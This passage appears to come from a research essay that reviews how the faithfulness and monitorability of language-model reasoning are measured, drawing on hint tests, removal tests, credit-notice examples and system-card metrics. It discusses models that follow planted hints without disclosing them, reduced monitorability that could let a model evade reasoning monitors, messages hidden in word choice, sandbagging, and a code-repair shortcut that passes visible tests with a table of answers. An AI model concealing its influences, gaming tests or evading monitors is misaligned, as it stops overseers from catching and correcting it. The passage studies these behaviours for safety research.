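For example, if 4 of 40 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10, faithful@10 is 0.70 and faithful@16 is 0.88. With the professor hint, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference to the small models with the metadata and black squares hints, but improved Qwen-3 32B's score with each of the three hints.

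Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which they attribute in their abstract to tight token limits. In the experiment, however, they varied the number of attempts, not the length of the texts. They chose not to raise the token limit because a model may stop early anyway.

They also argue that the curves count against the simpler explanation that models disclose hints at random. They say random disclosure would not produce a steady rise and would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But any fixed chance of disclosure per attempt produces a steady rise, and a tiny chance produces an almost flat curve. In their single-attempt results, Gemma mentioned the professor in 18% of switched answers and the metadata in 0.5%. If each attempt were an independent draw at those rates, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be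 96% for the professor and 8% for the metadata. That is close to the pattern they found, so the curves can't be used to determine whether models report hints selectively or disclose them at random.

Errors by the judge, the language model that looked for mentions, could also raise the professor curve. Compared with human labels, it wrongly reported a mention in 11% of the texts that had none. If such errors were independent across attempts, a model that never disclosed anything would score 0.84 at 16 attempts. The flat curves for the other hints suggest that the errors don't spread so evenly, but they could still account for part of Gemma's rise. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and those results held up.

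### When the omitted influence decided the answer

The best reply to the argument from incompleteness is that the test counts only cases where the answer changed after the researcher added the hint, so the hint isn't just one of thousands of omitted influences. Without the doctor's remark, the model diagnosed an infection from the same uric acid and swollen toe. A text that lists those findings and concludes "gout" wrongly suggests that they were enough to settle the diagnosis. It misleads the reader even if every sentence is true and the model left out the remark only to save space.

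Disclosure on a later attempt doesn't help clinicians, because each reads one explanation, usually the first. If one response in ten mentions the doctor's remark, nine clinicians in ten don't learn about it. Faithful@1 therefore describes what users get, although researchers may use faithful@k to find out what a model is able to disclose.

Zaman and Srivastava could answer that many things are decisive in this sense. A different wording of the question might also have changed the diagnosis, and nobody expects the explanation to mention that. This is a fair objection to requiring complete explanations in general. It is weaker for a hint that names an answer, because anyone checking a diagnosis would want to know that it relied on someone else's guess. The hint test can therefore show that an explanation left out something important, but not that the reasons it does give are invented.

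### Written reasoning as an explanation

Barez and colleagues start from the same premise about distributed computation but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that a single narrative can capture at most one of many simultaneous routes to an answer, so written reasoning does not by itself explain what the model did. They still want models to write out their reasoning, because it improves performance and helps people follow an answer, but they object to treating it as a view of the computation without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it this way, including 16 of 42 on medical AI.

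The two papers disagree more about what "faithful" means than about the facts. Barez and colleagues call reasoning faithful only if it is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. Omitting a hint therefore makes the reasoning unfaithful by definition. They don't require a one-to-one match with the computation, so they too allow some omissions. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, also require faithful reasoning to be complete, meaning that once we know the text of the reasoning, knowing the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.

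Redundancy is again a problem for the requirement that the conclusion depend on the reasoning. Barez and colleagues write that if a model gives the same answer after someone replaces an assertion with its opposite, that assertion is "irrelevant and should not be used". By that rule, if a model has more good reasons than it needs, so that reversing any one of them leaves its answer unchanged, none of them would count as relevant.

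METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) avoids the dispute over definitions by treating written reasoning as a scratchpad for hard tasks rather than as the model's account of its own thinking. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, calls consistent faithfulness "a very high bar" that most safety work may not require.

### Whether the hint test favors concentrated reasoning

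Removal tests favor concentrated computation because they score the size of an effect. The hint test uses an effect only to select cases, then scores the model's written explanation. If eight findings favor an infection and two favor gout, the doctor's remark probably won't change the diagnosis, so the test won't score that case. A model that copies the hinted answer is highly concentrated, but it fails the test unless its explanation mentions the copying. The test therefore catches some of the shortcuts that removal tests reward.

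The test favors influences that are easy to name. Suppose five findings favor gout, five favor an infection, and the doctor's remark in favor of gout settles the diagnosis. A text that lists the five findings for gout but omits the remark fails, even though it reports five of the six influences behind the diagnosis. A text that says only "The doctor suspects gout" reports one influence and passes. Influences with no obvious name, such as many slight effects of a clinic's habits, don't affect the score, because the researcher can't plant them in a sentence or search for them in the text. Young had to leave out a sixth hint, which moved the hinted option to the top of the list, partly because it added no words for the phrase method to find.

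Jia and colleagues compared a hint test directly with a removal test. They took science questions where a hint had changed the answer, and four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They then blocked each model's access to its reasoning and measured how much the probabilities of its answers changed. The probabilities changed less for Qwen, so the removal test ranked it as less faithful even though it acknowledged the hint more often. A different measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, ranked Qwen as more faithful, in line with the judges' results. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a hint test and a removal test can rank models in opposite orders.

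A strict judge could bring back a preference for concentrated reasoning. Sonnet judged whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the argument depended on it. A text that weighs the professor's opinion along with several other findings might fail that standard even though it mentions the professor. Some of the 883 texts that mentioned the professor and failed may be of this kind. Others may falsely present the answer as worked out independently, and the published counts don't separate the two.

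## Reasons to want concentrated reasoning

A faithfulness test that favors concentrated computation is unfair to accurate explanations of models whose computation is more spread out. But the property it favors may still be useful. When a model relies on only a few factors, people may find it easier to understand its decisions, notice misbehavior and fix mistakes.

### Short lists of reasons

People can act on only a few of the reasons they are given, so a useful explanation has to be short. A short explanation is accurate only if a few factors drove the decision. On this view, a model that has no short, accurate explanation deserves a low score.

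US credit law requires something close to such a list. A lender that refuses an application must give its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Lenders must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. Loan officers who use their own judgment must also give reasons, drawn from the parts of the record they actually reviewed.

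Suppose a lender adds up points for thirty factors. On each one, an applicant scores one point below the average for applicants who only just passed, so they miss the pass mark by thirty points. Any four factors account for 13% of the shortfall, and there are 27,405 equally good ways to choose four. If the applicant gained a point on each of the four, they would still be 26 points short.

An honest notice for this applicant is hard to write. The lender can't say only that the total was too low, because that reason is "insufficient" under the regulation, as quoted in the bankers' forum thread *reg b adverse action*. Naming four factors would wrongly suggest that they mattered more than the other 26. To be most honest, the lender would probably have to list all thirty under a few headings, such as "credit history", and say that none mattered more than the rest. The rule advises naming no more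 than four factors but allows more, though few applicants would find such a notice useful.

Whether a test should fail a four-reason notice depends on what the notice claims. Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test as a combination of three choices:

- which inputs to compare with the original
- how to assess the model's response to each one
- how to combine the assessments into a score

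Computing comprehensiveness involves three choices: removing the top-ranked features from the inputs, measuring the drop in score, and averaging the results. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Researchers agree that an explanation must make an accurate claim about the model's behavior, but a list of features leaves that claim unclear. The claim could be that the decision depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. The choice between these readings has to be justified based on the setting.

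They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among the factors using Shapley values, and names the factors with the largest shares. The choice of reference can change which reasons the notice gives. The official interpretation allows comparisons with applicants who just passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points each for income and length of residence. Applicants who just passed average 15 for income and 12 for length of residence, so income is the main reason when they are the reference. If the averages for all applicants are 13 and 16, using them as the reference makes length of residence the main reason. Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference near the pass mark, because the notice should show people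 where they fell short of approval.

Their framework supports part of the case for short lists. A notice that gives four "principal reasons" for the thirty-factor refusal makes a false claim, so it should get a low score. An attribution that gives each factor one thirtieth of the credit is exactly right, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.52, the lowest possible for a correct explanation of an additive model with thirty features. The need for short lists doesn't justify giving an accurate attribution a low score for being long.

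### Reasoning that a monitor can read

AI developers use monitors, usually other language models, to read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. These monitors can catch only what appears in the text. The more an answer depends on the text, the less the model can do without the monitor seeing it, so a test that rewards this dependence seems to reward safety.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why hard tasks should be easier to monitor. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. To work further on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it down and read it back in, so a long enough series of steps must go through the text. On easier tasks,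 models may write out their reasoning from habit, but Korbak and colleagues consider this less reliable because training could change the habit. One way they suggest to measure how much the reasoning matters is to alter the text and check whether the answer changes.

Experiments by METR support the argument. METR gave models math problems they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues were too complicated to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it. A monitor that saw the problem and the response, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used one, and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the others. It also detected about 99% of cases with clues simple enough to use without written reasoning, although models often did not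 mention using those.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows what can happen when a model needs its written reasoning less. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), OpenAI's monitorability tests measure whether a monitor can identify an outside influence on the response, the steps needed to solve the task, or a property of the final response. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes less incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI thinks the risk that Astra will evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning "is greatly expanded".

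This is a good reason to want answers to depend on the text as a whole, but not to want every sentence to be necessary. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives the formal condition that the text must contain information about the output beyond what the prompt provides. A model that writes twice that it plans to cheat has low step necessity, but a monitor has two chances to notice the plan.

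*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning without penalizing redundancy. A language model rates the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether the user can follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A text that gives eleven good reasons can get full marks even if six would be enough. On hard problems that the models had solved, all five models tested averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. Emmons and colleagues present these scores as an alternative to faithfulness, which they say nobody can measure directly.

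### Influences spread through the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that distributed judgment is harder to monitor. One task was to choose among ten possible thyroid diagnoses using 22 items of patient data. The paper examines cases where Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the text could not simply have rationalized an answer the model already had.

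To see whether an item mattered, they removed it from the patient's record and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. The share of correct answers that the item must have influenced is at least

(rate with the item − rate without it) / rate with the item.

If removing the patient's sex lowers the rate of correct answers from 50% to 40%, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the experiment, this share averaged 19% for sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine", but almost none of the models' texts included either as a reason.

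Bürger and colleagues checked whether the model could have added these influences at the end, separately from the written reasoning. They took reasoning the model had written without the item and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They put the item back into the record, kept the reasoning fixed, and asked for the answer. Restoring the item produced only about 7% of its full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps that were mainly about something else. They expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to spend enough consecutive steps mainly on the factor in question, but they have not tested this.

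This is a particular problem for holistic judgment. Adding up thirty small considerations takes many operations, but a model can do them in parallel, without the long series of steps that Korbak and colleagues say must go through the text. Bürger and colleagues' measure would miss such a judgment because it covers only items that change the rate of correct answers by more than eight percentage points. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

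### Mechanisms that people can correct

A mechanism with few parts should be easier to find, and once people find it, they can predict when it will fail and try to repair it. Gao and colleagues used a model's small circuit to predict its mistakes with brackets. Agarwal and colleagues could change most of the wrong signs in Llama 3.3 but almost none in Phi-4, which writes them redundantly.

Concentration also makes shortcuts easier to remove. A hospital can delete a printed header from its notes more easily than a hundred faint traces of one clinic's writing style. So if two models both rely on shortcuts, the one whose shortcut is concentrated is better. But a concentrated shortcut isn't necessarily better than a distributed computation that gets the right answer for good reasons.

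How easily people can correct a decision also depends on how the factors combine. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) raise a lender's risk score by 4 only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in risk score if corrected alone |
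|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons, chosen by Shapley value, would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

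If the 4-point penalty instead applies when either factor is bad, the Shapley values are still 2 and 2, but correcting only one factor doesn't remove the penalty because the other still triggers it. A measure of concentration based on Shapley values would treat the two systems alike, even though an applicant can remove the penalty with one correction in the first system and needs two in the second.

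If one correction can easily reverse a decision, so can one error. In the thirty-factor system, a false entry worth one point will rarely change the outcome. If the lender looked only at utilization, one false figure could decide the application.

### Reporting ease of oversight separately

These arguments give good reasons to prefer concentrated models in some settings, but they don't show that explanations of those models are more accurate. Researchers can measure both properties and report each under its own name. Edin and colleagues suggest entropy for reliance on few features. For contributions c that total 1, it is

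entropy = −Σ c × log₂(c),

and 2 raised to this power gives an effective number of features. It is 2.2 for their concentrated model, 3.6 for their spread model and 30 for a lender that weighs thirty factors equally. A bank that wants to give at most four reasons could reject the thirty-factor model on this basis without calling its explanations unfaithful.

A single score that combines the accuracy of an explanation with the concentration of the model's reasoning doesn't show which one needs improving. Low comprehensiveness can come from a model that relies on many features or from a wrong explanation. Raising the score would require changing the model in the first case and the explanation in the second.

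Davies and Bearman recommend separate reporting for written reasoning too. They ask developers to disclose five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and learn about the model's basic design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behavior gets past the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the model's actions

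Their audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report only some of these. They note that a model can do well on readability and faithfulness and still evade a monitor. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training a model to be more monitorable also tended to make its reasoning more faithful.

Requiring a short list of reasons has a drawback when the task is holistic. If the model still uses thirty factors, the list misleads the people who rely on it. If developers restrict the model to a few factors, it may make worse decisions. Suppose eleven independent cues each point to the right diagnosis 60% of the time. A majority vote of all eleven is right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for any three. The loss is usually smaller in practice because real cues overlap. A lender might reasonably accept the loss, since applicants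 have a right to reasons they can use, but a ten-point drop in accuracy would be hard to justify for a shorter explanation of a medical diagnosis.

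## Faithfulness scores in choosing and training models

Finally, the charge assumes that people choose and train models by their faithfulness scores. AI companies already publish scores related to faithfulness, but the main one now in use lacks the bias of step necessity. The published attempts to train models for more faithful reasoning are small experiments.

### Scores in system cards

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a document describing the new model's abilities and risks, included studies that used planted hints to test how faithful the model's reasoning was. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that this model used the hints much less often, which made the test less informative. A hint test can only score answers that a hint has changed, so a model that follows hints less often leaves fewer cases to score. In a later card, Anthropic wrote that it had no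 workable faithfulness test. Newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong.

OpenAI reports monitorability instead. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) promise to include it in future system cards as long as reading models' reasoning remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. They have also added scores to the cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3. The metric, g-mean², comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*. It multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.86, and one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI measures g-mean² with 13 evaluations.

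Guan and colleagues don't use faithfulness because they think it may be impossible to measure and is too strict a requirement. For example, a model multiplying long numbers may not write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then incomplete, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. The metric also does not penalize redundancy.

One part of the method does favor large influences. In some of the evaluations, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect its influence. They run each problem 30 times with the addition and 30 times without it, use 18 runs of each kind to check that the addition has an effect, and compute the score from the rest. A problem counts only if the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if the behavior occurs in 9 of the 18 runs without the addition, it must occur in at least 15 of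 the 18 runs with it. Such an evaluation would therefore miss most of the influences on a lender's model that weighs thirty small factors.

In an evaluation of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, the prompts mostly stopped causing sandbagging late in a training run. Without the filter, the researchers were then scoring the monitor on ordinary mistakes, so monitorability seemed to fall. With the filter, too few problems remained after about step 600 to report a score. Someone using the unfiltered score to choose between versions of the model could have wrongly rejected the later ones as less monitorable.

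OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It says it does this to learn how models behave and to add a layer of protection, so the lower score may not have prompted the monitoring.

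### General claims from one metric

Young objects to single faithfulness scores because they imply that faithfulness is an objective property of a model, when the score depends on who or what judges the reasoning. A related argument on AI safety forums is that different tests check for different failures. A model may settle on an answer before writing its reasoning, do useful computation as it writes without showing it in the text, or hide a message in its choice of words.

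Suppose a developer trains a model to write shorter reasoning. The model might look more faithful on a hint test because it discloses more of the hints it used, but less faithful on a test for hidden messages because it has also learned to pack hidden information into fewer words. The developer could truthfully report either result, but neither would justify the general claim that shorter reasoning is more faithful.

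Switching to monitorability does not fully answer this argument. A monitor might correctly predict from the text that a model will delete a file, even though the text conceals the model's reason for deleting it. Running every available test is not enough either, because several of them put models in situations they would never meet in normal use.

### Rewarding step dependence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Reasoning models usually earn the reward for a correct final answer. Basu and Chakraborty cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. They propose deleting a random reasoning step during training, then rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalizing it if the answer stays the same.

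A model can earn this reward by becoming fragile. Suppose it gains 1 point for answering correctly from the full text, then gains another point if deleting a step changes its answer or loses 1 if the answer stays the same. The table gives the average reward for three imaginary models on four-option questions.

| Model | Correct with full text | Answer changes after deletion | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
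| Accurate, fills in missing steps | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Accurate, fails when a step is missing | 95% | 95% | 1.85 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 75% | 0.75 |

With these weights, random guessing gets a higher reward than accurate reasoning that still reaches the same answer after a step is deleted. The model in the second row gets the highest reward. A model could achieve that result by writing each necessary calculation once and relying on all of them, or by learning to change its answer whenever the text has a gap, such as numbering that jumps from step 1 to step 3. The second method gets the same reward even though it doesn't depend on the content of the steps.

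The reward also discourages models from checking their work. A model that checks its arithmetic in the text can often recover its answer after one line is deleted, and it loses a point when it does.

Basu and Chakraborty tested two versions of the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 200 school mathematics problems. The average rewards were −0.14 and −0.13, compared with −0.34 for training on correct answers alone. They describe this as better task performance, but the methods used different rewards in training, so the numbers may not be comparable. They did not report accuracy and left measuring step necessity after training to future work.

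Their second version includes a safeguard meant to keep the model dependent on its steps. It tracks the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities with all the steps and with one missing, and requires it to stay above −0.05. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so every model meets this requirement. The measured value stayed at 0.0000035, so deleting a step hardly changed the answer probabilities. By this measure, the training produced almost no step dependence of either kind.

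### Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two other rewards and tested them more thoroughly. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a version of early answering. They cut the reasoning off after each token and record the probability of the model's final answer. With p(k) for the probability after k of the T tokens,

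CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, it is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Training uses only ten cut points in the text to save computation.

CIR has the same bias as early answering, because it is low whenever the first of many good reasons settles the answer. A model could therefore raise its CIR by giving its decisive reason last.

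The second reward, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether another model can follow the text. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then ask GPT-4o mini to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Unlike Basu and Chakraborty's step sufficiency, SR applies to the whole text and a high value is good. It does not penalize redundancy.

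They first trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the puzzles and SR on 17. To test whether low scores meant that the model did not need its reasoning, they also trained a version to answer directly. On puzzles where both scores ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was about 5 points less accurate than the direct one. On the others, it was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that low scores on both measures reflected unneeded reasoning rather than several good arguments for the same answer. In one case, the training left a Llama model writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

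Yu and colleagues then added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Adding either one generally raised both scores and left final accuracy about the same. Three further runs with CIR confirmed the accuracy result, although the model learned more slowly at first. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the SR runs because of the cost. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also checked a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and that score rose too.

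The rise in SR after training on CIR is the best sign that the reasoning improved. A model that had only learned to fail on unfinished text would score higher on CIR, but its text would be no easier for another model to follow.

The scores also rose when training did not reward them. On eight puzzles where both scores had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, then rewarded only correct answers. With 512 solutions, SR rose to about 0.75. Accuracy also tended to rise with more solutions, from about 30% with none to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So a model that learns a better method can improve its accuracy and faithfulness scores at the same time.

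### Restricting the direct route

Jia and colleagues change how the model learns instead of what it is rewarded for. They want information to pass from the prompt into the reasoning and from there into the answer, without a direct route from prompt to answer. They tried four methods:

- blocking attention from the answer to the prompt while computing each training update
- leaving that attention in place but preventing the update from strengthening it
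- letting only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update
- disturbing the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update

They tested the four methods on arithmetic problems that came with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint was right 75% of the time. A model with ordinary training learned to follow the hint and seldom mentioned it. All four made the model mention the hint much more often. Updating the model from the reasoning tokens alone also made it substantially more accurate when the hint was wrong.

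On a code-repair task, most of the methods exposed a shortcut, but none removed it. The models could pass the visible tests by writing a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the program. Under every method, they passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, a model almost never included the table in its reasoning. Three of the four methods made the table appear there much more often, the exception being the second, which leaves the attention in place.

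The benefit for wrong hints did not carry over to harder mathematics. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems without hints, then added wrong hints afterwards. Updating the model from its reasoning tokens preserved accuracy on ordinary problems, but it followed wrong hints about as often as a model with ordinary training. It revealed about 90% of the hints it followed, at least implicitly, while the ordinarily trained model revealed them less often as training went on.

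Better faithfulness scores therefore made cheating easier to catch without making the models' answers more trustworthy. This is useful to someone who reads the reasoning or has a monitor read it, but a buyer who sees only the score could mistake it for a sign of sound judgment.

### Step dependence and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Basu and Chakraborty tested for it by showing a model its own reasoning, followed by a wrong answer and the question "Do you agree?" Models with higher step-dependence scores tended to agree more often (rank correlation 0.53 across 11 models, p = 0.09).

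The correlation is very uncertain because the sample has only 11 models. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 9% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be slightly negative or very strong. Researchers would need about 26 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.53. The 11 models are also not fully independent, since two are modes of Grok-4, and the models' scores are averaged over different sets of tasks. The sample leaves out o4-mini, which had the highest step dependence of the 16 models in the main study, because it had only five sycophancy results.

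Basu and Chakraborty suggest that step-dependent models are easier to manipulate because they process what they read. But the reasoning in this test was the model's own and led to a different answer, so a model that followed it closely should have detected the mismatch and disagreed. If the correlation holds up, a better explanation would be that step-dependent models change their answers easily, whatever the reason.

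They propose multiplying the step-dependence score by one minus the sycophancy rate, and recommend checking the result before deployment. This combined score correlated at 0.66 with how often models noticed an altered number in their reasoning (p = 0.026). However, a model that answered "no" to every question would never agree with a wrong answer and would also appear to detect every error. They don't describe a comparison with unaltered reasoning, which would reveal such a model.

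### More honest or more brittle

Training for step dependence could make a model's reasoning a better guide to its answers, make the answers easier to disrupt, or do both. If a model takes its answer from its written reasoning, a mistake there will affect the answer unless the model checks its work. The table shows how measurements before and after training could separate the two effects.

| Measurement | More honest reasoning | More brittle reasoning | Who measured it after training |
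|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full text | Holds or rises | May also hold | Yu and colleagues, Jia and colleagues |
| Another model's ability to get the answer from the text | Improves | Stays the same | Yu and colleagues, Jia and colleagues |
| Changed answers after deleting an empty sentence, such as "Let me think" | Stay rare | Become common | None of the three papers |
| Open corrections of inserted errors | Hold or rise | Fall | None of the three papers |

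Accuracy with the full text cannot answer the question, because a brittle model may fail only when part of the text is missing or wrong. Tests of whether another model can follow the text support the honest outcome for the methods of Yu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues. Basu and Chakraborty did not measure any of the four after training.

Jia and colleagues came closest to testing damaged steps. They changed the value of the hint in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared how much each change affected the answer. They counted it as an improvement when the change in the reasoning had the larger effect. This shows whether the hint affects the answer mainly through the prompt or through the reasoning, but a model that copies any number it finds in its reasoning would also do well. To detect such copying, they would have to check whether the model corrects a wrong number.

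Researchers could check for this by running existing tests, such as Yee and colleagues' experiments with inserted errors and garbled characters, before and after training. If the model openly corrected fewer errors after training, or if a few garbled characters began to change its answers, the reward would have made it more brittle, even if its accuracy and faithfulness score had both risen.
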